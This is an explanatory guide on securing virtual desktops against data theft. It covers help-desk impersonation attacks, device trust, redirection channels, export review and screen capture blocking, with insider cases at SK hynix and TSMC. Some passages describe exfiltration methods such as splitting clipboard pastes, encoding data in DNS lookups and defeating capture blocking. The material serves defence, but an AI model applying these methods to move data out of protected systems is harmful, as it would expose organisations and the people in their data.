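Giving every user a dedicated device would be expensive, so it makes sense to start with the people whose access matters most. ETSI's *Privileged Access Workstations; Part 3* (2026) says trusted workstations are most critical for high-risk access, which includes privileged access that can expose sensitive data. It also warns that people will find workarounds if a solution doesn't meet their needs. For example, a user whose locked-down device can't join a client's video call may go back to her own laptop.

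### What researchers showed in 2014

At the Black Hat conference in 2014, security researchers Brodie and Shaulov showed that an attacker can steal virtual desktop login details from phones and tablets. Their paper, *Practical Attacks against Virtual Desktop Infrastructure (VDI) Solutions*, describes how they captured a user's VDI password with a commercial surveillance app that cost less than $50. In other tests, they intercepted login details on an Apple device and took them from the VDI app on an Android device.

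Their last test went beyond stealing passwords. Malware on an Android device recorded the screen during a session and sent keystrokes that made the virtual desktop copy an open document to the clipboard. The malware then collected the text, so the attacker didn't have to read it from images of the screen. Turning off clipboard redirection would have blocked that step, but the malware could still have recorded the screen.

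None of the tests relied on a flaw in a particular VDI product. Brodie and Shaulov worked for a company that sold mobile security, so they had a commercial reason to stress the danger. The apps and phones in the tests are long out of date, but the researchers' conclusion that VDI depends on the integrity of the device still holds.

### How callers got into virtual desktops in 2026

Criminals have since done much the same thing with a phone call and ordinary screen-sharing software. *Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that Google's security company Mandiant investigated between January and May. The group behind it, which Mandiant calls UNC3753 and others call Luna Moth or Silent Ransom Group, targeted dozens of US organizations in legal, financial and professional services.

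An attack often began with a harmless-looking email about an invoice, with no link or attachment. The email was apparently meant to worry the employee enough to make the next step believable. Someone claiming to be from the company's IT help desk then phoned and asked the employee to join a screen-sharing session.

In several cases, the callers used Zoom to take control of an employee's personal laptop. They then opened the Windows 365 or Citrix client and entered the company's virtual desktop. From there they searched shared drives and document systems for material such as tax forms, client agreements and Social Security numbers, gathered what they found and sent it out. Many attacks took less than one business day from first contact to extortion.

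In one case the group took 1.7 GB from the employee's local OneDrive folder, then moved to a VDI session and took another 14.4 GB. Reams and colleagues don't say whether the employee was using a personal laptop. The first theft was possible because company files were stored on the endpoint, which VDI is meant to prevent. In the second, the group sent data out with a file-transfer program, which restrictions on the session host's outbound traffic could have blocked.

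If the thieves could have extracted data only by recording the screen, taking 14.4 GB would have required about six and a half hours at the 5 Mbit/s upper bound, or 58 days at the rate Wei measured. Even at the faster rate, the employee's laptop would have had to stream for most of a working day.

The Silent Ransom Group mostly works from the first computer it reaches, stealing files that the computer's owner can open. A partner at a law firm may be able to open a great many. The FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026) notes that the group makes little effort to gain extra privileges before stealing data. Steen (2026), in *Ransomware in focus*, reports the same pattern from cases handled by the incident-response firm S-RM.

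### Why multifactor login didn't help

Multifactor login checks that the right person is signing in, and that person was present in these attacks. An employee who believes the caller is from the help desk can enter her password and approve the prompt herself. If she has already signed in, the caller can use the open session.

Phishing-resistant login, which the FBI recommends, also doesn't stop an attacker who controls the mouse on an employee's laptop. It prevents a fake website from collecting a login that works on the real one, but here the employee signs in to the real service from her usual laptop, so the login succeeds.

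Reams and colleagues recommend allowing only company-owned devices to sign in to virtual desktops. That would have blocked the route through personal laptops, even if an employee cooperated and the login was valid. Bloomberg Government's *Lewis Brisbois Cyberattack Shows Shift in Big Law Threat* (2026) describes how the law firm hurriedly cut off personal devices from its internal network in June after callers posed as its IT staff. It isn't clear who the callers were or whether they got in.

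Using a company-owned device wouldn't have been enough by itself, because the group also persuades people to install remote-control tools on work computers. Reams and colleagues therefore want organizations to block unapproved tools of this kind and consider restricting the remote-control feature in Zoom and Teams. Antivirus software is a poor substitute for these measures because, according to the FBI, it is unlikely to flag legitimate support tools.

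The same restrictions should apply on the session host. Otherwise a caller could ask the employee to start screen sharing inside her virtual desktop, and her laptop's security would not prevent it.

Staff also need a way to check who is calling. The FBI advises organizations to tell employees how IT support will contact them and prove its identity. A simple rule is to hang up and call the help desk at the number in the company directory. This costs almost nothing, but people have to remember it under pressure, so the technical blocks are still needed.

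Defenders should prepare for more than this exact script. Law360's *Hacker Group Targeting Law Firms Returns With New Tricks* reported in November 2026 that a group attacking law firms since at least 2023 had returned with a new method. Limiting which devices can connect still helps if the callers change their story.

### Comparing four kinds of device

A personal laptop is the hardest device to trust because its owner decides what to install and who else uses it. An NCSC researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine warned that organizations can't perform all their functions securely with personal devices alone, however well they configure the devices.

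A managed laptop is better, but management may restrict very little. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* describes a basic managed profile that lets people run any application and visit any website, as long as the laptop has anti-malware and threat-detection software. That laptop is still untrusted under NCSC's rule. The company can monitor and fix it, which is valuable, but a malicious download can still compromise it.

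Thin and zero clients remove most of the programs an attacker could exploit, which can make buyers complacent. *High Assurance Whitepaper* (2023), by the security vendor Becrypt, points out that even a zero client runs code that may have flaws or be tampered with. Many thin clients also store settings. A zero client may also be too simple to run the monitoring software that would reveal a compromise.

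The devices also differ in how well they support attestation, which lets a server check a device's identity and the software it started with. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can hold a private key and keep software from copying it. When the computer connects, the server sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server verifies the signature. The chip can also sign a record of the software that loaded at startup, and the server compares that record with an approved version.

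A thief who has only the contractor's password can't pass this check from his own computer. If he controls her laptop, though, he can connect from there without copying the key. The laptop can also have a clean startup record and still be running a remote-control program she opened an hour later.

The table gives rough judgments. Prices vary, so the cost column shows what an organization has to pay for.

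| Device | Exposure to malware | Attestation | Cost to the organization | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal laptop | High: the owner can install anything | Weak unless the owner lets the company manage it | No purchase, but support for many different machines | Someone else controls the laptop and uses the session |
| Managed laptop | Medium, or lower if web and email run elsewhere | Good with a TPM and company-controlled settings | Purchase, updates and monitoring | The user installs or approves a remote-control tool |
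| Locked-down thin client | Low: few programs and little to download | Good on some models; buyers should check | Purchase and updates, plus a second device if staff keep their laptops | Flaws in its software, or hardware someone plugs in |
| Zero client | Lowest | Varies; may prove identity but report little about health | Like a thin client, with less choice of display protocol | Flaws in its built-in software, or hardware someone plugs in |

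A managed laptop that opens web pages and email in an isolated browser is a sensible compromise for most staff who handle sensitive data. Staff can travel with it, and the company can control what runs on it. A thin client suits a fixed desk, especially if its user needs nothing outside the virtual desktop.

The robot company from the earlier example worries most about criminals breaking into laptops, so it should rule out personal laptops for its 150 developers and 30 designers. An attacker who hijacked the session of someone who administers the virtual desktops could reach everyone else's, so administrators should get dedicated workstations that are never used for email or web browsing. This adds little cost because there are so few administrators.

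The 20 outside testers are a harder case. ETSI recommends supplying outside administrators with a device where possible, and the company could do the same for its testers. It might reasonably let them use their own laptops if the bug tracker holds only routine reports, but 20 managed laptops would be worth the cost if the tracker also lists unfixed security flaws.

### Hardware attached to the device

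Some attacks happen outside the computer, where software may not detect them. A video recorder between the computer and its monitor can pass the picture along and keep a copy. A small USB device can identify itself as a keyboard and type commands. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Using remote desktop clients* (2011) also warns that someone could attach a hardware keylogger to an unattended computer to record what the user types.

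The session host is unlikely to detect any of these because it can't inspect the cable that carries the picture to the monitor, and a fake keyboard's keystrokes look the same as a real one's.

Administrators often use a network KVM (for keyboard, video and mouse) to operate a computer from elsewhere. It captures the video output and imitates a keyboard and mouse, so an attacker who controls one can remotely see what the user sees, and type and click as the user, without any malware. A zero client offers little protection against this, and attestation still succeeds because the computer's software hasn't changed.

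The estimated limits on how fast malicious recording software can leak data through the display also apply to recording hardware. An uncompressed full-HD picture, refreshed 60 times a second, may reach the monitor at about 3 Gbit/s, but if the endpoint received it as a 5 Mbit/s stream, it contains no more of the company's data than that stream did.

Either the user or someone who gets near her desk has to attach the hardware. The FBI reports that when phone calls fail, the criminal group UNC3753 sends someone to the office who claims to need a backup of the computer and plugs in a storage device. Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, reviewed messages in which a law firm's representative said the firm knew an intruder had copied files to a flash drive in its New York office.

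A virtual desktop helps against the flash drive because the endpoint has few files to copy, provided drive redirection is off. It helps much less against a recorder or fake keyboard. The FBI's alert describes only storage devices, but a visitor who can plug in one of those could also plug in a recorder or fake keyboard.

The best defenses here are physical. Reams and colleagues recommend confirming a technician's visit with the help desk or the technician's employer, and escorting the technician throughout. An organization can also lock the computer and its cables in an enclosure, disable spare ports and inspect desks. Limiting which USB devices the computer accepts makes an attack harder, but a fake keyboard can copy the identity of an approved model. A laptop has fewer exposed cables than a desktop because its screen and keyboard are built in.

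These measures work poorly in someone's home, where the company can't control visitors or easily inspect the desk. The company may want to restrict its most sensitive sessions to the office. RAND also has a rule against personal devices for work with model weights.

### Deciding whether to admit a session

An organization can combine these precautions into a series of checks, starting with the device.

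1. **Device identity.** The system checks that the device is one the company has approved, preferably using a key held in a TPM. ETSI says remote access services should limit connections to trusted devices where appropriate. An unknown laptop fails here even if its user has the right password.

2. **Device health.** The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests checking that the device has current patches, up-to-date security software and a working firewall. A device that fails can get limited access or none until someone fixes it. The check should also look for unapproved remote-control tools. Much of this information comes from the device itself, so malware with enough control can falsify it.

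3. **Location.** NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published with partner agencies in January 2026, includes location among the factors that can decide whether to allow a connection. A company might allow email from anywhere but open design documents only in the office or at an approved home address. Network addresses give only a rough location, and a VPN can disguise it. Location also can't expose an attacker who is working through the contractor's own laptop.

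4. **User.** The contractor proves her identity with phishing-resistant multifactor login. The system can also compare the attempt with her usual habits, another factor NCSC lists. A login at 3 a.m. might be innocent, but it is a reason to ask for more proof.

5. **Fresh authentication for sensitive actions.** The system asks her to confirm her identity again before she exports files, opens an unusually sensitive folder or changes a security setting.

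Some sign-in services prompt for the password before checking the device, which is acceptable if no session opens until every required check has passed. Repeating the device checks during the session matters more, because the contractor's laptop could be healthy at nine o'clock and under a caller's control at ten.

In the UNC3753 cases that began on personal laptops, a strict device check would have stopped the callers at the first step. The location and user checks could have passed, since the real employees were at their usual laptops. The health check might have caught a remote-control tool, but only if someone had configured it to detect one.

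Fresh authentication may not stop a persuasive caller, because the employee may approve whatever he asks her to. It works better if the request appears on a separate device and describes the action. A prompt on her phone to approve sending 14.4 GB of client files to an outside server would conflict with the caller's story about fixing her account, whereas a generic prompt to confirm her identity would fit it.

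## Controlling the clipboard, file transfer and printing

A contractor who has properly logged in on an approved laptop can still take a file home if the session lets her copy and paste it. Redirection has several channels, and files can leave the server through any one left open.

### How data travels beside the picture

A remote session carries several streams of data over one connection. One stream carries the screen images, and others, called virtual channels, carry the data for redirection. VMware describes the clipboard as one of these channels in its documentation for an old release of Horizon, another virtual desktop product.

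When the contractor copies a paragraph in her virtual desktop and pastes it into a program on her laptop, the session host sends the paragraph to the laptop as text, which malware there can read directly.

Drive redirection makes the laptop's disk appear as a drive inside the session. Printer redirection sends print jobs to the laptop's printers. USB redirection connects a device plugged into the laptop, such as a memory stick, to the session host.

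These features overlap, so blocking one may leave the same data another way out. According to Microsoft, turning off drive redirection through its management tools also stops people from copying files through the clipboard, but text and images can still be copied. A memory stick can reach the session as a drive or as a USB device. If the laptop has a virtual printer that saves documents as PDFs, a user can print a document from the session to save it as a file on the laptop.

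Setting names can also mislead. When Microsoft turns USB redirection off by default, webcams keep working, because a different kind of redirection handles them. An organization that wants webcams off has to block them separately.

### Why each direction needs its own setting

Citrix's *Configuration* page describes a separate clipboard policy for each direction, because data moving from the session to the laptop may be a leak and data moving the other way may be an attack. For example, a contractor who writes reports in the virtual desktop may need to paste in her notes but have no reason to paste anything out.

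Administrators can easily block the wrong direction. Citrix's "Restrict client clipboard write" policy stops people from copying out of the session, because pasting on the laptop involves writing to the laptop's clipboard. An administrator who reads "client write" as "writing by the client" would expect it to block copying into the session. Copying a harmless sentence each way after changing the setting takes a minute and shows which direction is blocked.

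Blocking the inbound clipboard slows an attack but doesn't prevent it. Malware that controls the laptop can type a malicious script into the session instead of pasting it. A 5 KB script would take less than two minutes at 50 characters a second. The block also stops honest users from pasting long passwords from a password manager.

### Defaults and limits in two major products

Microsoft now turns off clipboard, drive, USB and printer redirection by default on new systems. *Host pool redirection defaults changing in Azure Virtual Desktop* (Derek_Su, 2025) announced the change for new host pools, which are groups of session hosts that share settings. Existing pools keep their settings. *Enhanced security defaults for Windows 365 Cloud PCs* (Derek_Su, 2025) extended the new default to Microsoft's ready-made desktops, but only to those created or rebuilt after the change. A company that set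 up its desktops in 2024 may therefore still have all four channels open.

Citrix leaves the clipboard open in both directions by default.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which setting applies when two conflict. According to the clipboard documentation, the most restrictive setting applies, but according to the host pool announcement, settings in the Azure portal override those made through other management tools. An administrator can avoid the problem by blocking a channel in both the portal and the other tool. The clipboard documentation also describes two-way copying as the default in one paragraph and marks the clipboard as unavailable by default in another, so testing the default is more reliable than looking it up.

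Turning a channel back on can also fail. Customers commenting on the Windows 365 announcement reported that pasting didn't work on new machines, including one who had already applied the documented override.

Both companies also let administrators limit the kinds of data people can copy. Citrix's *Clipboard Redirection* page lists plain text and images as separate formats, so an organization can allow one without the other. Allowing only text stops casual copying of pictures and files, but it doesn't stop someone who knows how to convert a file into text. The usual method makes the file about a third larger, so a 3 MB drawing becomes 4 MB of text.

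A size limit helps with that, but users can get around it by copying data in pieces. Citrix's *Clipboard transfer size limits* explains that the limit applies to each copy-and-paste operation and that an oversized paste fails completely. There is no limit unless an administrator sets one. With a 1 KB limit, the contractor could still copy a 20 KB research memo in 20 pieces. Copying 5 MB of source code would take 5,000 pastes, too many to do by hand, but software making one paste a second would finish in about 83 minutes. An organization that needs a firm limit has to cap the total each user can copy per day or turn off outbound copying.

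### Blocking everything first

Blocking every channel and restoring the few that people need is safer than searching for dangerous channels and blocking only those. If an administrator forgets about a channel when everything is blocked by default, it stays blocked until a user complains. If she blocks only the channels she has identified as dangerous, one she forgets stays open and may leak data without anyone noticing.

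The first step is to list the ways data can enter or leave, including those that don't involve redirection. The table shows how the robot company might start with its developers and designers.

| Channel | What it can carry | Starting setting | When to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipboard, session to laptop | Text, images and sometimes files | Off | Rarely, since staff can request an export |
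| Clipboard, laptop to session | Notes, commands and malicious scripts | Off | For developers who often paste commands, as plain text only |
| Laptop drives | Whole files, both ways | Off | Almost never |
| USB devices | Whatever the device stores or does | Off | For a particular device, such as a test controller for a robot |
| Laptop printers | Whole documents | Off | Almost never, since staff can use office printers |
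| Webcam and microphone | Pictures and sound | Off | For people who join calls from inside the session |
| Web, email and file transfer from the session host | Anything the user can open | Blocked | For named services that the work requires |

Each exception should apply only to the people who need it and have an end date. If three designers among 180 virtual desktop users need a USB device for a two-month project, the exception should cover only those three and expire when the project ends.

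Exceptions can also depend on the device. Microsoft's *Context-based Redirections (Preview)* describes a feature that allows or blocks the four main channels according to the user, the network and whether the device meets company rules. With this feature, a developer could paste text from a managed laptop but not from her own. Microsoft advises testing from both kinds of device, because an older policy may override the new one. Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 365 Enterprise and Windows 365 Flex* dates the Windows 365 preview to June 2026.

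### The session host's own way out

These settings do little if the virtual desktop has an unrestricted web browser, because the contractor can still email the design document to herself from inside the session. The UNC3753 group used a file-transfer program in much the same way.

Like redirection, the session host's outbound connections therefore need to be blocked by default, with a firewall that permits only a short list of destinations. Most hosts need to reach a sign-in service, internal file servers and a source of security updates. Few need the whole internet, and staff can use an isolated browser outside the session for general browsing, such as reading the news.

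People can still take data out through an approved site if they can open their own accounts there. Suppose the robot company lets its developers reach a public code-sharing site to download libraries. A developer could upload the control software to a private account on the same site, and the firewall would register only a connection to an approved address. To prevent this, the company could keep a local copy of the libraries and block the site. AI coding assistants pose a similar problem if they run on an outside vendor's servers, because they send the vendor some of the code they work on. The company would have to run the assistant on its own network or decide to trust the vendor with the code.

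Data can also leave through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up the numeric address of a website. A program on the session host can put stolen data into the name it looks up. For example, looking up "price-4200.thief.example" sends the price to whoever runs thief.example, even if the firewall blocks every connection to that site. An internal DNS server that answers only for approved names closes this route. Operators of secure research systems raised this concern in UK TRE's *Breakout discussion* (2023) and concluded that they needed a secured DNS service.

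### A worked configuration from the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, publishes the design and settings of its "data safe haven", a system for research on sensitive data. Each project gets its own isolated environment, which researchers open through a remote desktop in a web browser.

*Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) sets out the reasoning and sorts projects into five tiers, from public data at Tier 0 to data at Tier 4 that could endanger people or attract states and serious organized criminals. The table combines the paper's tier definitions with the settings in the Alan Turing Institute's *Built-in technical controls* and *Turing security configuration*.

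| Control | Tiers 0 and 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical data | Public, or intended for publication | Low-risk confidential data, or personal data with identities well disguised | Other personal data, or commercially sensitive data |
| Copy and paste | Allowed | Blocked both ways | Blocked both ways |
| File transfer to the user's device | Administrators only | Blocked | Blocked |
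| Internet access from the session | Open | Blocked except for a few required addresses | Blocked except for a few required addresses |
| Public software packages | Straight from the internet | Any package, through the institute's own repositories | Only packages on an approved list |
| User's device | Any | Own device, through the institute's VPN | Managed, with no administrator rights |
| Place | Anywhere | Anywhere | A space where outsiders can't see the screen |
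| Approval for exports | Two people | Three people | Three people |

The Alan Turing Institute generally doesn't use the safe haven for Tiers 0 and 1, where it considers ordinary cloud services with sensible controls sufficient. It also doesn't run Tier 4 environments, according to its *Security objectives* page, so the configuration offers no tested model for data that a state would try hard to steal.

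Copying is blocked completely from Tier 2 upward, while the rules on devices and places become much stricter only at Tier 3, because the tiers face different threats. Arenas and colleagues consider well-meaning researchers who bend the rules one of the main risks at Tier 2, and blocking the clipboard is a cheap way to discourage them. Outside attackers become a serious concern at Tier 3, which justifies the expense of managed laptops.

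A project's tier depends on both the data and what researchers plan to do with it. Arenas and colleagues give the example of a study that uses public social media posts to identify people who may have an undiagnosed neurological condition. The resulting list of names would be highly sensitive, but a company that labels only its input files would miss that.

The robot company could use a simpler version of the scheme. It would apply the Tier 3 settings to its control software, the Tier 2 settings to routine internal documents, and none to published manuals.

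### Sending exports through a reviewed transfer point

People need to get some data out of the isolated environment. Designers have to send drawings to suppliers, and researchers have to publish their results. If the organization has blocked every other route, it can send all exports through one place and inspect them there.

In the Alan Turing Institute's system, a researcher puts files in a folder called "output", which she can write to but can't download from. According to the institute's export procedure, a data manager reviews a request form and sends it to the responsible people for signature. At Tiers 2 and 3, these are the head of the project, a representative of the data provider, and an independent referee. A system administrator creates an access token for the transfer only after the form is signed.

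The referee, who has no stake in the results, is there to judge between the researchers and the data suppliers, who have opposite biases. Arenas and colleagues point out that researchers lose time when a project is classified too strictly, whereas data suppliers bear more of the risk when it is classified too loosely.

Splitting an export by sensitivity can make the review easier. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data egress process* suggests separating a harmless written report from a sensitive dataset derived in the same project, so that the report can go out under lighter rules. The process also forbids sending sensitive data by email, even if it is encrypted.

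A transfer point should keep a copy of everything it releases and record who asked for it, who approved it and where it went. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a leaked drawing can't tell whether it left through the approved route.

### What reviewers and filters can recognize

A reviewer can easily spot a customer list in a file labelled as a sales chart. It is harder to notice that a table of average salaries by department reveals someone's exact salary because one department has only one employee. For this reason, Arenas and colleagues want referees to see the script that produced the results as well as the results. They don't believe anyone can properly audit a spreadsheet for this purpose because, unlike a script, it doesn't record every step in order.

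Trained AI models are even harder to check. A model may have memorized some of its training data, and nobody can tell by reading its weights. Arenas and colleagues call the question "very subtle" and recommend expert review. In 2019 they knew of no guidelines for checking the outputs of complex machine learning methods.

Human review also takes a lot of people when there are many users. UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers, and nearly 5,000 researchers use its cloud platform each month. It estimates that checking their exports by hand would take around 80 people working full-time.

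In April 2026, UK Biobank learned that an export route had failed. Its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes how someone removed participant data from the platform and listed it for sale on a consumer website, in breach of the agreement that researchers and their institutions had signed. The data didn't include names. BioNews, a genetics news service, reported that UK Biobank worked with the British and Chinese governments to get the listings removed.

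UK Biobank suspended access while it introduced a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of exports, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. By November it planned to reopen in phases, with closer vetting of researchers and their institutions, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

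A size limit works well against someone trying to copy an entire large database, but a few fields from every record can fit in a small file. An identifier, an age and a diagnosis code can fit in 20 characters, so a file with these details for 500,000 people would be about 10 MB, which is smaller than many legitimate results files.

UK Biobank is also developing an automated "airlock" that would use AI to distinguish results from participant data. It already does something similar for code that researchers post on public sites. Its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* describes a fast scan that searches the full history of every file for patterns such as participant ID numbers. An AI system then reads the project's description and files to judge whether they contain real participant data, and people check its findings.

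A pattern scan is fast and takes little compute, but anyone can get past it by deleting the ID column. An AI reviewer might still detect that the file has one row per patient. Neither can read an encrypted archive, so a transfer point should reject any file it can't open. It should also convert documents to simple formats where possible, because a spreadsheet may have hidden sheets and a presentation may contain the full data behind a chart.

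Filters are worst at catching ideas. A sentence such as "train on the hardest examples last" contains no ID number, secret label or suspicious file type, and a reviewer outside the field may not recognize its value. Someone can also hide data in innocent-looking numbers, such as the last decimal places of a results table. Rounding the figures leaves less room for this but doesn't eliminate it. Review is therefore good at stopping mistakes and careless theft, but much weaker against a skilled insider who needs to take only a few pages.

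### Printing

Printing a protected document creates a copy that no server can track or delete. The simplest control is to block printing, which suits people who can do all their work on screen. For everyone else, the session host should send jobs over the internal network to an office printer. If jobs go to a printer at home, the company can't control who picks up the pages, and the "printer" may be a program that saves the document as a file.

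Turning off printer redirection doesn't affect office printers, because the session host reaches them directly. An administrator has to block or permit those separately.

With held release, the printer holds a job until the user taps a badge or enters a code. This keeps confidential documents from sitting unattended in the tray and confirms who collected them. It does not stop an authorized employee from taking the pages away.

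Identifying marks can help trace printed pages. A printer can add the user's name and the time to each page, or hide a code in a pattern of faint dots. A visible name also makes people more careful not to leave pages on a train. But a thief can cut off the margin or retype the text, and the company can use the marks to trace a leak only if it gets hold of a leaked copy.

Logs record who printed what, but they achieve little if nobody acts on them in time. An employee of the South Korean chipmaker SK hynix printed thousands of pages about solving problems in chip manufacturing shortly before leaving for the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2022. SK hynix banned data storage devices and kept thorough logs of printing, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-SK hynix worker sentenced to 1.5 years in prison* (2024).

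The trial court found that she had printed about 4,000 pages, and reports of the appeal repeated that number. It is a better figure than the roughly 3,000 pages given in the Asia Business Daily's *Hynix Technology Smuggled to Huawei*, which was published before the verdict.

According to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Employee at SK Hynix Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*, the employee printed 4,000 pages over four days at a poorly secured branch in Shanghai. The court thought it reasonable to suspect that she had carried out about 300 pages a day in a backpack and shopping bags. Removing all of them at that rate would have taken about 13 days, so she either continued after the printing ended or left some pages behind. The company's records showed what she had printed but not where the pages went.

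The former SK hynix worker said she had printed the documents for study and to hand over her work. The trial court didn't believe her and sentenced her to 18 months in prison, though it noted that nobody had established whether she used the technology. In May 2025 an appeals court raised the sentence to five years, according to IANS's *Chinese ex-SK hynix worker sentenced to 5 years in prison*. Her case is separate from that of another former employee, who printed and photographed documents.

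It isn't clear whether she used a virtual desktop, but one that allows printing would leave the same route open. At 3,000 characters a page, 1,000 pages a day is about 3 MB of text, nearly four times what the insider with a phone could photograph in a day.

A simple alert could have caught this pattern, because few engineers print 1,000 pages in a day and an employee who is about to resign has more reason than most to take documents with her. A limit of, say, 50 pages a day without a manager's approval would have inconvenienced almost nobody and stretched the printing of 4,000 pages over 80 working days.

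### When staff go around the controls

If an export takes a week to approve and a customer wants the drawing today, someone will photograph the screen. Others will retype figures or ask a colleague with looser settings to send the file. Some will keep working copies outside the protected system to avoid asking at all.

Arenas and colleagues call this "workaround breach" and treat it as a separate risk from accidents and attacks. The people involved mean well and often have the technical skill to get past a barrier. Arenas and colleagues argue that classifying data too strictly can increase the danger, because staff stop believing the rules have a purpose. They also think modest obstacles are worthwhile even if a skilled person could defeat them, because an obstacle makes people notice that they are about to break a rule.

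The best remedy is to make the approved route quick for routine work. In the Turing design, a data supplier can agree at the start of a project that certain outputs, such as a particular summary statistic, may leave without its approving each one. The project's head then only needs to consult a referee. The robot company could do the same for drawings that go to suppliers who have already signed confidentiality agreements.

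The company should also work out how many reviewers it needs before it turns the other channels off. If each of the 30 designers exports two drawings a week and each review takes ten minutes, that is ten hours of work a week. One person could handle it part-time, with a second to cover absences. Without a second reviewer, exports would stop when the first went on vacation, and the designers would find another way to send their drawings. The company should also measure how much time staff lose waiting for reviews.

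A sudden drop in export requests is worth investigating. A project may have ended, but if the designers are still sending drawings to suppliers, they have probably stopped using the transfer point.

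## Limiting screen capture and phone cameras

A designer who stops trying to move data out through the transfer point can still take a screenshot of her virtual desktop or photograph it with her phone. A setting can block most screenshots. Phone photos are much harder to prevent, and courts have recently sent engineers at two large chipmakers to prison for helping to copy secrets with cameras.

### How a window stays out of screenshots

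On Windows, the Desktop Window Manager combines all the open windows into the picture on the monitor. Screenshot tools normally copy that picture, but a remote desktop client can have Windows leave the client's window out of the copy.

Microsoft's *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)* describes two versions of this request. The older one leaves the window in the capture without its contents, usually as a black rectangle. The newer one removes the window, so the capture shows whatever was behind it. With a black rectangle, unlike with the newer version, the viewer can see that something was hidden, as the security firm IOActive explains in *The DRM Flag That Isn't DRM*.

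The exclusion also applies to screen sharing in programs such as Zoom and to Recall, a Windows feature that saves frequent snapshots of the screen for the user to search later. Without the exclusion, Recall could build an archive of the contractor's virtual desktop sessions on her laptop's disk. IOActive notes that managed devices have Recall removed by default, while the owner of a personal laptop decides whether to use it.

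The request changes only the copy that Windows gives to capture tools. The monitor still gets the full picture, so a phone camera or a video recorder on the monitor cable can capture everything. Microsoft isn't consistent about how much protection this gives. Its *How do I make it more difficult for somebody to take a screenshot* (2013) calls the request "just an obstacle, not a security measure". But IOActive points out that Microsoft's documentation for Recall calls it a "DRM flag", which suggests strong copy protection (digital rights management).

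Malicious software on the laptop can also get around capture blocking. According to IOActive, a program that runs code inside the protected application can turn the blocking off, and software at the display driver level can capture the picture without being affected by it. Capture blocking therefore depends on other defenses to keep malicious software off the laptop.

Paid video services use a stronger method, in which secure hardware decrypts the video and keeps it where the operating system can't copy it. This stops even a user with administrator rights from recording a film with software, but she can still point a camera at the screen.

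### Which clients honor the request

Administrators usually turn on capture blocking centrally, but the client app on the endpoint enforces it, so they need to know what happens when someone connects with a client that can't block capture. The table draws on Microsoft's *Enable screen capture protection in Azure Virtual Desktop & Windows 365*, Citrix's *System requirements and compatibility* and VMware's 2023 documentation for Horizon, which Omnissa now sells.

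| Product | Clients that block capture | What happens to other clients | Detail to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Virtual Desktop and Windows 365 | Windows and macOS; iPhones, iPads and Android devices if a separate app policy also blocks capture | The system refuses the connection, including from a web browser | The setting affects only new sessions, so users have to sign out first |
| Citrix App Protection | Windows, macOS, iOS, Android and certain versions of Linux | They can't open protected desktops or applications | Android lacks Citrix's protection against keyloggers, so a desktop that requires both won't open there |
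| Horizon | Windows and macOS | The administrator has to restrict them with another setting | Blocking is off by default, and a Mac option can allow recordings even when it is on |

Screen capture protection is less reliable on Macs. Microsoft warns that some Mac applications may not fully respect it and recommends Windows endpoints for highly sensitive content. Many desktop applications use the Electron toolkit. Electron's *BrowserWindow* documentation says that newer Mac programs built on Apple's ScreenCaptureKit will record a window even when it is set to be excluded, because of an intentional change in macOS.

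In the Apple Developer Forums thread *ScreenCaptureKit sample initially omits application with NSWindowSharingType NSWindowSharingNone*, a developer reported that Apple's QuickTime immediately captured a window with this setting, while Apple's sample program at first left it out. An Apple engineer asked for a bug report. A company with Mac users should test its remote desktop client with QuickTime and the meeting software its staff use, and repeat the test after each major macOS update.

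### What capture blocking is good for

Capture blocking may do more against a caller posing as the help desk than against a dishonest employee. The UNC3753 group used Zoom to take control of personal laptops and then opened the company's virtual desktop. According to Citrix's *App Protection features*, meeting programs such as Zoom capture a blank screen instead of protected content. A caller who can't see the virtual desktop will struggle to search its folders.

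He could still talk the employee through each click, or ask her to start a Zoom call inside the virtual desktop, where blocking on the laptop has no effect. Microsoft has a stricter option that also stops programs on the session host from capturing the screen. It would prevent screen sharing through that Zoom call, but could also interfere with anyone who needs to present from inside the session.

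With the milder option, Microsoft says that staff can still share their remote desktop through Teams in supported configurations. In other configurations, colleagues may see only a black screen. With Citrix, a user who has one protected and one unprotected virtual desktop open can't take a screenshot of either, even when the protected one is minimized. Citrix lets administrators exempt a specific capture program for troubleshooting but advises closing the program as soon as the troubleshooting is done.

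Citrix's analytics service also logs attempts to take a screenshot of a protected session, including the device and the name of the capture program. Most of these users will have pressed Print Screen out of habit. Asking them what they needed is still worthwhile, because someone whose screenshot fails may photograph the screen with a phone instead.

### TSMC: documents opened for a former colleague

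Chen Li-ming left the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for the local subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking equipment. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced him to 10 years in prison. Chan reported for the Associated Press that, according to the court, Chen photographed, copied and passed on TSMC's trade secrets to help Tokyo Electron improve its bids as a supplier. The judge said Chen mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work.

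The secrets included data on TSMC's 2-nanometer manufacturing process. The Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 reports in *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) that in August 2023 Chen began asking former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops while he photographed the screens. The Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji reports in *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026) that these meetings took place in restaurants and private homes and that the colleagues logged in to TSMC remotely.

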